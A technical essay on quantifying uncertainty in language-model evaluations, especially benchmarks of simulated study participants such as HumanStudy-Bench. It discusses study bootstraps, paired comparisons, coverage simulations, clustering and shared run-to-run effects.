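*The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (Clark, 1973) argued for using the larger error in psycholinguistics. Psychologists compared, for instance, how a sample of people responded to samples of two kinds of words. Their statistics accounted for the choice of people but treated the words as fixed. A significant result therefore applied only to the words tested, yet the researchers presented it as a finding about language. Clark proposed treating both people and words as random.

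*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applied the same idea to language models. It treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from an unseen "super-population" of questions, and the score as an estimate of the underlying skill. *L2-Bench* (2026) follows this approach, treating its 1,000 language-teaching tasks as a sample of the tasks that could have been in the benchmark.

In Miller's example, each question has an equal chance of any difficulty and the model answers it once. Two thirds of the variance then comes from randomness in the model's answers, so asking each question repeatedly reduces the variance a lot. Repetition helps much less in HumanStudy-Bench, where each study score already summarises dozens or hundreds of participants, and the number of studies mainly limits the precision of the total score.

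Sälevä and colleagues measured how much standard errors change when the bootstrap redraws the datasets instead of keeping them fixed. They used a benchmark that tests whether models can find names in text, with 61 datasets in 51 languages and scores from 0 to 100. With the datasets fixed, the standard errors of the average scores were mostly between 0.1 and 0.5 points. When the bootstrap also redrew the datasets, every standard error was at least 0.5 points and many were much larger. Average scores varied between languages with a standard deviation of 6 to 14 points, while new training seeds or new test sentences typically changed a score by 1 to 1.5 points.

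They also simulated an evaluation with only ten of the 61 datasets. The clearest difference between two models shrank from 42 standard errors to 3.6. If noise within the datasets were the only source of error, using fewer datasets would have reduced the difference to only about 17 standard errors. Most of the loss came from variation between datasets. These were tests of language skills, so the ratio of variation between datasets to noise within them may be different for simulated participants, but HumanStudy-Bench's studies are at least as varied as one task in many languages.

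The narrow target still suits someone who wants to know whether a new version of an agent does better on the same 12 studies, since they don't need to account for variation between studies. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* gives the example of a driving theory test with published questions, where the goal is to answer those particular questions. The wider class of studies is also hard to define. Liu and colleagues selected their studies for well-documented methods and later supporting evidence, not at random, so 0.072 at best describes uncertainty about other studies that would pass the same selection.

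Liu and colleagues describe the benchmark in both ways. They say that agreement concerns "particular effects under particular experimental conditions", which fits the narrow target, but also that the benchmark evaluates an agent's general capability, which requires the wide one. Most people would consult such a benchmark before simulating a study that is not in it, and for them 0.0115 is far too small.

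Even 0.072 is too small an error for predicting the score of a single new study. That score varies around the average with a standard deviation of about 0.25, and adding the uncertainty of the average itself gives 0.25 × √(1 + 1/12), or 0.26. A total of 0.5 would therefore be a poor predictor of whether a particular simulation will agree with its human counterpart.

### The study bootstrap

A study bootstrap estimates the wider error by repeatedly drawing 12 studies with replacement from the 12 available and averaging their scores. The study is the independent unit, so each study keeps its observed score. The method is useful for complicated totals such as the concordance coefficient, but for a plain average it only approximates the standard deviation of the study scores divided by √12.

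With 12 studies, the approximation is not very good. The bootstrap standard error is about 4% too small, at 0.069 instead of 0.072, for the same reason as with a small number of player groups. An interval of 1.96 bootstrap standard errors extends 0.135 on each side, while the usual t interval, which allows for estimating the spread from only 12 values, extends 0.159. For bell-shaped data, a standard deviation estimated from 12 values also has a random error of about 21%, so the true standard error could easily be 0.06 or 0.09.

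More redraws would not help, because they all reuse the same 12 scores. If the benchmark lacks a kind of task on which a configuration would fail completely, the study bootstrap cannot account for that failure.

The 12 studies may not be independent draws. Four of them are strategic games, for example, and similar studies may have similar scores. If the correlation between scores within each of the benchmark's three domains were 0.1, the design effect for groups of four would be 1.3, and the standard error would rise from 0.072 to 0.082. The increase can be much larger. For a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error.

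Leaving out one study at a time can make a total score seem more stable than it is. In the companion account, Liu and colleagues did this for the effect-size score and got values between 0.160 and 0.195. They concluded that no single study drives the result. But each omission removes only a twelfth of the studies, so the score usually can't move far. The jackknife corrects for this by scaling up the differences. A range of 0.160 to 0.195 implies a jackknife standard error between 0.024 and 0.058, depending on where the other ten values lie. Even if no single study dominates the score, another set of 12 could give a noticeably different one.

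### Differences between two configurations

Comparing configurations requires the error of a difference. If the errors of totals A and B are independent, their variances add:

SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

If two totals each have a standard error of 0.0115, their difference has a standard error of 0.0163. The totals would have to differ by about 0.032 for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level.

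A paired comparison also uses the correlation r between the two errors:

SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r · SE_A · SE_B)

The analyst pairs the two models' scores by subtracting one from the other in each study, then analyses the 12 differences. Two models tend to score low on the same questions, so pairing improves precision, a gain Miller calls "free". If the scores have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference. (Miller's worked example gives a reduction of a third, but the formula gives a half.) *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* reports that pairing lowers the typical standard error of a difference from 6 to 4 percentage points on a programming test with 164 questions.

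This gain exists only when the questions or studies are random. If the 12 studies are fixed, their difficulty contributes no error, so pairing has nothing to remove. The remaining errors come from separate model calls and are normally independent. If both configurations use the same list of personas and the target includes other lists, however, the errors are not independent, and the bootstrap should draw the same personas for both.

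The table shows both targets for 12 studies, with a standard error of 0.04 within each study and a standard deviation of 0.25 between study scores. For the wider class, it uses an assumed correlation of 0.8 between the two configurations' scores across studies.

| Target | SE of one total | SE of a difference, unpaired | SE of a difference, paired |
|---|---|---|---|
| These 12 studies | 0.0115 | 0.0163 | 0.0163 |
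| A wider class of studies | 0.072 | 0.102 | 0.046 |

Pairing more than halves the error for the wider class, but the error is still almost three times as large as for the fixed studies. Most of the remaining error arises because one configuration tends to do better in some studies and worse in others. *DEPART* (2026), a comparison of seven models on about 18 benchmarks in 54 languages, includes this variation as a random interaction between model and benchmark and describes such statistical models as standard in psycholinguistics.

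Each study's difference can be divided by its standard error before averaging. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* recommends this for combining benchmarks of very different sizes, because the noise in a test of 100 questions can make its average with a test of 10,000 too noisy. The method suits simulated participants less well, because two configurations that answer a study almost unanimously have tiny standard errors, so a trivial difference between them could outweigh all the other studies. If both are unanimous, the standard error is zero and the division is impossible.

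Readers can also use a leaderboard to make many comparisons at once. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models and tested all six pairs at the 5% level. At least one pair looked significantly different in 19% of 2,000 simulations. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, reduced this to 4%. In real data from six models and 1,497 shared questions, five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before the correction and three after it. Pairing scores by question lowered the standard error from about 0.016 to 0.013 but did not change the number of significant differences before the correction.

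HumanStudy-Bench's forty configurations form 780 pairs. If all forty were equally good, about 39 pairs would still differ significantly at the 5% level. With the Bonferroni correction, two totals would have to be about four standard errors apart to differ significantly. For the 12 fixed studies in the example above, this raises the required difference from 0.032 to 0.065. For the wider class, it would be about 0.18 even with pairing, and somewhat more after allowing for the small number of studies.

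## Simulations that test whether bootstrap intervals cover the true value

Two scores 1.96 standard errors apart differ significantly at the 5% level only if intervals of that width contain the true value 95% of the time. Nobody can check this on real data, because the true value is unknown. Statisticians therefore simulate data from a source whose true score they know, such as a model that answers correctly with probability 0.70. They generate thousands of datasets and compute an interval from each. The share of intervals that contain 0.70 is the method's coverage.

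Low coverage usually means the standard error is too small. In the earlier example with four dependent answers per participant, the naive standard error was too small by a factor of 1.67. If the estimates are normally distributed, a nominal 95% interval built from that standard error covers the true value only 76% of the time. Coverage far above 95% is also a problem, because the intervals are wider than necessary and hide real differences.

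### Rival ways of resampling repeated answers

In July 2026, engineers at Indeed published a coverage experiment for models that answer the same question several times. They simulated a model that sorts inputs into four categories and is right 70% of the time. Each dataset had 100, 200 or 400 inputs, with up to five calls per input. The calls on one input form a cluster, like the answers of one simulated participant. For each setting, they generated 2,000 datasets and resampled each one 5,000 times. The interval ran from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the resampled scores.

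With 200 inputs and a single call each, the ordinary bootstrap covered 96.0% and its intervals were 0.127 wide on average. With more calls, the engineers compared four schemes. Each cell gives the coverage and then the average width:

| Scheme | 2 calls | 3 calls | 5 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redraw inputs, keep all their calls | 95.0%, 0.090 | 94.8%, 0.075 | 95.2%, 0.059 |
| Redraw inputs, then calls within each input | 98.7%, 0.110 | 98.7%, 0.095 | 98.9%, 0.078 |
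| Redraw inputs, pick one call from each | 99.6%, 0.127 | 100%, 0.127 | 100%, 0.127 |
| Reduce each input to its most frequent answer | 95.3%, 0.126 | 6.7%, 0.109 | 0%, 0.089 |

With 2,000 datasets, a coverage near 95% has a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points, so the coverage in the top row is consistent with the target of 95%. Coverage was also close to 95% with five calls on 100 inputs (94.8%) and on 400 inputs (95.8%).

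The second scheme counts the noise from the calls twice, so its intervals were 31% too wide with five calls. Intervals that wide should cover the true value about 99% of the time, and these did.

Picking one call per input fails for another reason. The score averages all five calls for each input, but each redraw uses only one, so the redrawn scores are less precise than the actual score and the interval is too wide.

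Taking the most frequent answer from repeated calls changes the quantity being estimated. If a model is right 70% of the time on each call, the majority of three calls is right 78% of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3), so the interval settles around 0.78 and misses 0.70. Two calls don't cause this problem if ties are broken at random, because the accuracy is then the same as for a single call. Asking each simulated participant a question three times and keeping the majority answer would cause the same problem. If each participant says yes with probability 0.82, about 91% of the majority answers would be yes. The interval would be fine for a study of majority answers, but humans in the original experiments answered once.

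The differences between the schemes depend on the intraclass correlation, which was 0.025 in the invented data. Inputs in that data differed only by category, with the model's accuracy ranging from 62% to 77% across categories. When Indeed's engineers ran real models on mathematics and biology questions, the correlations for the difference between two prompting methods ranged from about 0 to 0.89. At 0.89, with five calls, the second round of redrawing would widen the interval by only 1%.

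The simulations also tested Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, because it isn't a simple average. With 100 inputs and five calls, coverage fell slightly to 93.9%. The BCa interval, a standard correction for skewed scores, raised it to 94.2%. But kappa is much closer to linear than PAS, so this is only weak evidence that the intervals would have good coverage on HumanStudy-Bench.

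### Small samples

Indeed's true accuracy of 0.70 is an easy case for the bootstrap. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, drew 100 true accuracies evenly between 0 and 1. For each accuracy, they generated 200 datasets at each size of 3, 10, 30 and 100 answers. At 100 answers, nominal 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. This approximation treats averages as bell-shaped, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies. Bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95%, even with 10,000 redraws each.

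Most of the shortfall in coverage comes from datasets whose answers are all right or all wrong, because their intervals have zero width and miss the true accuracy. When every true accuracy is equally likely, every number of correct answers from 0 to N is also equally likely, so these datasets make up 2/(N + 1) of the total. That is 2% with 100 answers, 6% with 30, 18% with 10 and 50% with 3.

This is a problem for evaluations with simulated participants, who are often nearly unanimous. If 95% of a configuration's participants would say yes and a condition has 39 of them, a 1.96-standard-error interval has 86% coverage, calculated from the binomial probabilities. Almost all the misses are samples in which everybody says yes. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which contains every true rate that a simple test would not reject given the data. For 39 yes answers out of 39, it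 runs from 91% to 100%. When the true rate is 95%, as in this example, its coverage is 96%. They also recommend a Bayesian interval that starts from a uniform prior, which for yes-or-no answers is equivalent to adding one imaginary answer of each kind.

Neither interval applies directly to PAS, which has a similar weakness near its ceiling. Suppose that in the lieutenant experiment a configuration's true rates of yes answers are 16 in 21 and 6 in 21, so its expected PAS is about 0.82. In about one sample in ten, the gap between the conditions is 14 people or more instead of the expected 10. PAS is then about 0.95 with a bootstrap standard error of 0.04 or less, and the whole interval lies above 0.82. These misses, together with those from samples where the gap is unusually small, reduce coverage to roughly 80 to 85%.

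### Few clusters

Adding participants doesn't improve bootstrap coverage much if they all belong to a few clusters. *Use of the bootstrap in analysing cost data from cluster randomised trials* (Flynn and Peters, 2004) simulated medical trials that assign whole clusters of patients, such as those of one hospital, to a treatment. Each arm had 6, 12 or 24 clusters of 25 to 100 patients, and the costs were strongly skewed. Across 20,000 simulated trials per setting, bootstrap intervals covered the true value in 86.4% to 93.8% of trials, depending on the setting, while intervals from a standard formula that allows for clusters covered it in 93.5% to 94.8%. For the same total number of patients, many small clusters gave better bootstrap coverage than a few large ones.

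Flynn and Peters also tried a second round of redrawing within clusters, but first pulled the cluster averages toward the overall mean to remove the noise that would otherwise count twice. This version did better than redrawing whole clusters, though never as well as the formula. So redrawing within clusters can work, but it needs this correction.

In other simulations, the bootstrap's undercoverage also becomes small somewhere between 20 and 50 clusters. *Variance Inference Beyond the Sandwich for Asymptotically Linear Estimators with Second-Order Remainders* (2026) reports bootstrap coverage of 87% with 10 clusters, 93% with 30 and 94% with 50. In *Nonparametric analysis of nonhomogeneous multistate processes with clustered observations*, coverage was 92 to 94% with 20 clusters and 94 to 95% with 40 or 80. Intervals that ignored the clusters covered the true value only 73 to 91% of the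 time, and their coverage was no better with 80 clusters than with 20.

For a plain average of normally distributed cluster scores, the t distribution gives the coverage without simulation. An interval extending 1.96 bootstrap standard errors on either side of the average covers the true value 91% of the time with 12 clusters, 87% with six and 75% with three. The 91% figure would apply to a bootstrap that resamples HumanStudy-Bench's 12 studies, if they were a random sample. The 75% figure would apply to a beauty contest game with three groups of players.

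Cameron and colleagues tested a remedy called the bootstrap-t. It computes a new standard error within every redraw and records how many of these standard errors the redrawn score lies from the original, so the interval allows for uncertainty in the standard error. With 5 to 30 clusters of 30 observations, tests that ignored the clusters rejected a true hypothesis 43 to 50% of the time instead of 5%. Resampling whole clusters with the bootstrap-t reduced this to about 8%. For PAS, the method would require a second bootstrap inside every redraw, which takes computing time but no model calls.

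All these data are invented, but a coverage experiment can also use real answers. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) had a small model answer a large pool of mathematics problems and treated its score on the whole pool as the true value. Qiu then repeatedly drew evaluations of 100 problems from the pool. The problems came from templates, each of which produces many variants of one problem. Templates accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the model's success, so ten variants of one template gave little more information than a single variant.

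| Templates | Problems from each | Coverage, ignoring templates | Coverage, redrawing templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 | 2 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 | 5 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 | 10 | 51% | 85% |

Coverage exceeds 95% in the top row because each evaluation used a large share of the available templates, so the scores varied less than the intervals imply.

In a second test, with 40 programming tasks, intervals made by redrawing whole software projects covered the true value 91% of the time with eight projects, 82% with four, 53% with two and 0% with one. With one project, every redraw contains the same tasks, so the interval has no width. Qiu instead used other problems to estimate how much templates differ, and widened the ordinary intervals to account for those differences. This brought coverage on the mathematics problems to at least 93%, even with ten templates. An evaluator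 of group games could likewise use earlier runs to estimate how much groups differ, as long as the same configuration played in them.

### Precision without a known truth

In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) used resampling to decide how many simulated participants they needed. Their participants rated how it would feel to win or lose small sums of money, and chose between gambles and sure amounts. They started with an earlier dataset in which each of ten models had played 60 participants. They resampled 5 to 60 participants from it, drawing 100 samples of each size, and measured how much the estimates varied. Separately, they varied the number of trials per participant, using 10 to 80 ratings or 18 to 78 choices.

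The standard errors were roughly proportional to one over the square root of the sample size. Under that rule, halving the sample would make the standard error 41% larger, and the median increase was 44 to 46%. Going from 30 to 60 participants, or doubling the trials, would typically have reduced the standard error by only 0.5% of the estimate's value, so Marks and Vollberg considered 30 participants sufficient.

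The square-root pattern says nothing about whether the estimates are right. If someone draws n values with replacement from 60 fixed values, the average of the draws has a standard deviation of s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the 60. This holds for any 60 values, including ones that resemble no human's answers. The analysis tells an evaluator how many participants give a desired precision, but it has no true value against which to count hits and misses. (It would not even do that for PAS, whose expected value changes with the sample size.)

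In their results, Gemini 3 Flash rated gains much more intensely than equal losses. The difference in the scale of the two ratings was 24.3, with a 95% interval of 23.6 to 24.9. This estimate is precise but does not match the human experiment that the task follows, in which people rated gains and losses about equally. Simulating 6,000 participants instead of 30 would narrow the interval without bringing the estimate closer to the human result.

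Marks and Vollberg say that their intervals cover variation in the stimuli, their order and the model's random word choices, for one configuration at one time. They collected the main gambling data on one day, through a service that may send requests for the same model to different installations over time. Resampling the participants from that day can't show how participants simulated on another day would have answered.

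### Variation that the invented data leave out

A coverage experiment also leaves out variation between runs unless its author builds it in. Indeed's engineers assumed that calls are independent once the input is known, and they warn that a provider's system could violate this. Suppose their model's accuracy also shifted between runs, for all inputs together, with a standard deviation of 0.03 around 0.70. With 200 inputs and five calls, the bootstrap standard error would still be about 0.015, but the scores would vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.034. Coverage of the long-run accuracy would drop from 95% to 62%. With 20,000 inputs it would be 8%, because the interval would be a tenth as wide but the shifts would be just as large.

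None of these simulations contains such a shift. Qiu's real mathematics data don't contain one either, because the model generated all its answers once and every evaluation reused them. The good coverage of cluster resampling therefore holds for repetitions within a run. It would be easy to add a shared run effect to the simulated data, but choosing a realistic size for it requires running real evaluations more than once.

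## Repeated runs compared with bootstrap errors

A simple model shows when a shared run effect, which resampling a single run can't reveal, makes the bootstrap error too small. Let the score of one run be

S = μ + u + ē

where μ is the average score over many runs, u is the shared run effect and ē is the average deviation of the N participants. If u has a standard deviation of ω across runs and single participants have a standard deviation of σ, the variance of the score over runs is

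Var(S) = ω² + σ²/N

The participant-level bootstrap estimates only the second term. If every run draws fresh, independent participants who share nothing, ω is zero and the bootstrap already estimates the run-to-run variance in the score.

Adding the variance between repeated runs to the bootstrap variance can count the randomness of a model's answers twice. Sälevä and colleagues had four models answer each question in a reading test five times. Averaged over languages, the standard deviation between repetitions was 0.41 to 0.76 points of F1, a score from 0 to 100 that penalises both missing and extra material. Redrawing the questions gave 0.59 to 1.24 points. They add the two variances, which gives a total standard deviation of 1.47 points for the model with the 1.24-point bootstrap figure. But the score on each redrawn question already contains the randomness of the model's answer. If the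 model samples its answers independently, the 1.24 points cover both sources, and 1.47 is almost a fifth too large.

### The crossing point

Suppose the score is the share of participants who say yes, and they split about evenly, so σ is 0.5. If the shared run effect has a standard deviation of 0.02, the two terms are equal at N = 0.5² / 0.02² = 625.

| Participants | Bootstrap SE | Actual SD over runs | Coverage of a nominal 95% interval |
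|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | 0.080 | 0.083 | 94% |
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.054 | 93% |
| 625 | 0.020 | 0.028 | 83% |
| 5,000 | 0.007 | 0.021 | 49% |

With 39 simulated participants, the bootstrap error is only 3% smaller than the actual variation between repeated runs. With 5,000, it is a third of that variation, and simulating more participants would mainly shrink the reported error, with little effect on the actual variation.

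The crossing point comes earlier when simulated participants resemble one another. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compared simulated answers with those of people in Singapore who took part in the World Values Survey. On average, the simulated answers kept only about 24% of the human standard deviation with one sampling method and 23% with the other. If σ falls from 0.5 to 0.12, a drop to 24%, and the shared effect stays at 0.02, the two terms are equal at 36 participants. The question on homosexuality kept the most, 70%, which would put the crossing point at 306. A small bootstrap error may therefore mean only that the participants hardly differ, which doesn't limit the shared effect.

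The original study fixes the sample size for PAS, so it is useful to compare the bootstrap error of the score with the run effect on the score. A shift in the answers does not necessarily change the PAS by a similar amount. In the chairman experiment, the PAS stays at practically 1 when the answers change by a few percentage points, and it was also practically 1 in most redraws. In the lieutenant experiment, one fewer yes answer among the 21 people in the first condition lowers the PAS from 0.90 to 0.84. A shift that raises the yes answers equally in both conditions has little effect on the score, which depends mostly on the gap between the conditions.

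Shared effects matter more in a total score. Suppose each of 12 studies has a bootstrap error of 0.04 and a run effect with a standard deviation of 0.04. If the run effects are independent across studies, each study score varies by √(0.04² + 0.04²) = 0.057, and the total by 0.057/√12 = 0.016. If one effect moves all 12 scores together, only the participants' noise averages out:

SE(T) = √(0.04² + 0.04²/12) = 0.042

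The propagation formula uses only the bootstrap errors and gives 0.0115 in both cases. This is too small by a factor of 1.4 in the first case and 3.6 in the second, even though the individual studies look the same in both.

### What participants in a run can share

**A changed model.** The provider may replace the model without changing its name. *AI-generated survey data*, an online review, reports that Bisbee and colleagues got substantially different results from the same survey prompt in April and July 2023 because of undisclosed updates to ChatGPT. Such a change happens all at once, so five runs on the same afternoon will probably all come before it or all come after it. Their spread then does not measure how much results differ between this month and next.

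**Numerical nondeterminism.** Servers process requests in batches, and the makeup of a batch can slightly change the calculations. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company. At temperature 0, where a model should always pick the most likely next word, 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different answers. With software that made the calculations independent of the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical. *MARO* (Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that variation under supposedly deterministic settings can change the ranking of models.

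For simulated participants at temperature 1.0, this is probably a minor problem. Each request involves random word choices, and the numerical differences mostly add a little more randomness to each participant separately, which the bootstrap captures. It could matter at temperature 0 under the blank design, where all participants have the same prompt and the state of the server may be the only source of differences between their answers.

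**One set of personas.** Suppose an evaluator builds 320 participants from 20 personas, using each persona 16 times, and answers from the same persona have an intraclass correlation of 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 15 × 0.2 = 4, so if every run draws new personas, the standard deviation of scores across runs is twice as large as predicted by a bootstrap that treats all 320 participants as independent. Resampling whole personas, each with all 16 participants, would fix this. If the evaluator keeps the same 20 personas in every run, repeated runs can't reveal the problem. The standard deviation would then be about 11% smaller than the bootstrap predicts, but the result could still depend heavily on which 20 personas the evaluator chose.

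Some programs shuffle the answer options or materials once and show every participant the same order. Suppose an option gains 10 percentage points when it comes first and loses 10 when it comes last. The shared run effect then has a standard deviation of 0.10, and the crossing point is at 25 participants. Position can have a much larger effect. Didenko and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4 chose the option in one position up to 91.67% of the time. Shuffling separately for each participant turns a position preference into differences between participants, which the bootstrap can measure.

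### Testing for a shared run effect

The test needs R complete runs, each with freshly generated participants:

1. Compute the study score in every run, and the variance s² of these R scores.
2. Compute the bootstrap variance in every run, and take the average v.
3. Compare the two. The difference s² − v estimates ω², the variance of the shared run effect.

If the participants share nothing, s² and v should be about equal. The difference can be negative by chance, in which case ω² is usually estimated as zero.

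A few runs give a poor estimate of variance. With five runs and normally distributed scores, the 95% interval for the true run-to-run standard deviation extends from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, and s² must be at least 2.4 times v for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. The last column of the table gives the chance of detecting a shared effect as large as the bootstrap error, which would double the variance.

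| Runs | 95% interval for the run SD, as multiples of the estimate | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 to 6.3 | 22% |
| 5 | 0.6 to 2.9 | 31% |
| 10 | 0.7 to 1.8 | 49% |
| 20 | 0.8 to 1.5 | 72% |
| 30 | 0.8 to 1.3 | 85% |

So five runs that agree about as well as the bootstrap predicts are weak evidence that nothing is shared.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* simulates a test of 100 questions with five answers each, and estimates the variance of the test score either from the five run totals or from the variation within each question. The estimate from the totals has about 500 times the variance of the within-question estimate, but the within-question estimate misses shared effects. Bootstrapping participants has the same tradeoff. It gives a fairly precise estimate of the participants' noise, while a handful of run totals gives an imprecise estimate of everything that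 varied.

A benchmark with many studies can detect run effects more reliably by combining the studies. In the example with 12 studies, if the run effects are independent across studies, averaging the ratio s²/v over all 12 raises the chance of detection with five runs from 31% to about 96%. If one effect moves all the studies together, they no longer provide 12 separate pieces of evidence, but the variance of the total is then 13 times what the propagation formula predicts, and five runs would detect this about 95% of the time. An evaluator should therefore test both the single studies and the total. Based on the published cost of one pass, five full passes through HumanStudy-Bench would cost between $1 and about $52 per configuration.

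The distribution of PAS is far from bell-shaped, and the bootstrap can miss rare low scores near the ceiling. The evaluator can instead pool the participants from all five runs and, within each condition, randomly assign them to five artificial runs of the original size. Repeating this a few thousand times shows how much the study score varies between runs when run membership has no effect. If the real runs differ from one another more than the runs in 95% of the artificial sets do, a shared effect is likely. This test does not assume a bell curve or use the bootstrap variance, but it still relies on only five real runs. If participants interact, the evaluator has to assign whole pairs or groups.

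Five runs of 320 participants should not be pooled and scored as one study of 1,600, because PAS depends on the sample size. The right summary is the average of the five study scores. Its standard error is s/√5, which includes participant noise and any run effect that varied between the runs.

The runs also have to differ in whatever source of variation the evaluator wants to measure. They should be days or weeks apart to detect changes at the provider, and each needs a new persona set to detect an effect of the personas. When comparing two configurations of the same model, it helps to alternate their requests within each run, so that a disturbance that affects both equally cancels out of the difference between them.

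### Repeated surveys with simulated respondents

Sun, Lee and colleagues (2024) published the most direct test in *Random Silicon Sampling*. They asked GPT-3.5 how 5,441 simulated Americans would vote in the 2020 presidential election, and repeated this ten times with newly drawn personas. Biden's share ranged from 56.6% to 58.0%, with an average of 57.43% and a standard deviation of 0.46 points.

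For independent votes, the binomial formula gives a standard error of

√(0.574 × 0.426 / 5,441) = 0.0067

or 0.67 points. The ten runs therefore varied slightly less than participant noise alone would predict. This is unremarkable, since ten independent runs would agree at least this well about one time in ten. There is no sign of a shared run effect. The 95% interval for the true run-to-run standard deviation goes up to 0.83 points, which leaves room for a shared effect of at most about 0.5 points. The shared effect of 0.02 in the earlier example would have produced a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, so it would have been obvious here.

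Sun and colleagues also tried smaller samples. With 108 personas, Trump led with 51.6%, and they suggested that at least 200 respondents may be necessary. Participant noise for 108 personas has a standard error of 4.8 points, so the result is 1.9 standard errors from the average of the large runs. This noise could explain the result without a shared effect, and a bootstrap of the 108 answers would have shown how uncertain the result was.

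The result transfers well to other simulated participants in one respect, because the design used fresh personas with separate answers, as the bootstrap assumes. But it comes from one question with two possible answers and a model that is now old. The method of drawing personas can also matter even when results vary little between runs. Sun and colleagues drew each characteristic separately, so a persona's party, age and church attendance each came from the right overall distribution, but the combination didn't come from a real person. When they used the complete profiles of real respondents, Biden's share was 55.6%, lower than in any of the ten runs.

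Runs agreed too closely in *ChatGPT vs Social Surveys*. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 to draw random members of the American population, and compared ten batches on sex, age, race, education, income and region. Independent batches would give F values scattered around 1, but these were all below 1, including 0.19 for age, 0.12 for education and 0 for sex. They took the lack of significant differences between batches as evidence that the batches were independent.

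In a further 30 samples of 200 people, women made up 49.9% on average, and the census figure of 50.9% was outside the 95% range of the samples. The standard deviation between samples must therefore have been below roughly 0.5 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for independent draws. A bootstrap of one sample would have overstated the run-to-run variation at least sixfold.

This can happen if a model produces many people in one conversation and balances the sexes as it goes. Each new person then depends on the earlier ones, and this dependence, rather than chance, makes the estimate s² − v negative. Such balancing can't happen across separate calls, so the finding applies to the cheaper practice of asking a model for 200 respondents at once, but not to benchmarks where a program draws the profiles and each participant has its own conversation.

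*A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) recommends repeated runs for simulated surveys of security experts because a single run can hide instability. The two surveys above suggest that this instability is not necessarily larger than participant noise. But neither survey used a multi-study score or deliberately spread its runs over time to catch changes in the model.

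### Repeated runs on test questions

There is more data on evaluations with right and wrong answers, though repetition plays a somewhat different part in them. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, from December 2025, compares prediction noise (from repeated answers) with data noise (from the choice of questions). For differences between models at temperatures from 0.7 to 1, prediction noise was usually larger. On a test of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half the standard error from prediction noise. On a test of predicting what code does, prediction noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise dominated at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same.

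Prediction noise corresponds closely to the variation between participants under the blank design, where every participant is a repeated answer to the same prompt. The same arithmetic therefore applies, but the proportions can't be carried over because they depend on how hard the questions are and all come from tests of correctness. They also can't be used to estimate the size of shared run effects.

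The same work gives one clear example of a shared effect, from comparing copies of a model that differ only in the random seed used in training. On one question-answering test, pairs of copies differed significantly more often than chance would allow, and on a sentence-completion test less often. If a provider retrains the model between two runs of an evaluation, the retraining could have a similar effect on the simulated participants, and its size would probably depend on the study.

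In June 2026, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, examined code evaluation. They gave 16 models 99 programming problems, with five attempts at each, so every model had 495 attempts per prompt. (They call each attempt a run.) The obvious analysis pools the 495 attempts as if they were independent. The resulting interval was wrong in both directions:

- For performance on new problems of the same kind, it was typically too narrow by a factor of 2.05, because five attempts at one problem give much less information than attempts at five problems.
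- For performance on these 99 problems, it was typically too wide by a factor of 1.96, because it treated lasting differences in difficulty as random noise.

In simulations with a known answer, the pooled interval almost always covered the average over the existing problems, but it covered the average over new problems only 60 to 72% of the time. When Zhou, Wen and colleagues resampled the problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbours on the leaderboard were statistically indistinguishable.

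More attempts at each problem would have done little to reduce uncertainty about performance on new problems. On average, models got the same result on all five attempts for about 80% of the problems. Even infinitely many attempts would have narrowed the interval by only 14% for the median model, and by 23% at most. Didenko and colleagues cite another example, in which going from one repetition to 20 raised the generalizability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365. This coefficient is roughly the share of variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between the things measured.

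The warning about pooling also applies to simulated participants, with personas or studies in place of problems. Five runs of the same 12 studies still cover only 12 studies, and repeating runs with the same personas doesn't add personas. The factors of about 2 don't carry over, because they reflect how strongly success depends on the problem at a temperature of 0.3.

The code data also allow a limited test for shared effects. The average pass rates of 14 comparable models on the first to fifth attempts were 60.3%, 59.7%, 60.3%, 60.0% and 59.5%. Their standard deviation was 0.36 points, while independent attempts would be expected to give about 0.60. With a second prompt, the standard deviation was 0.52 points, compared with an expected 0.57. The test therefore detected no shared effects. But all five attempts were requests in the same batch job, and their numbering didn't reflect their order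 in time. Zhou, Wen and colleagues point out that they could not have detected gradual drift at the provider or a stored answer that the server returned every time. For the same reason, these data can't show how much the results would differ in another month.

*AMLworld-Compact* (October 2026) tests whether models can recognise money laundering in records of bank transfers. Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi and colleagues ran seven models with two kinds of prompt on two datasets, five times each, always with the same transactions. For each of these 28 combinations, they report the standard deviation between runs and the standard error from sampling only some of the harmless transactions. The standard deviation was larger in 18 combinations and the standard error in 10. The ratio of the standard deviation to the standard error ranged from practically zero to about 14.

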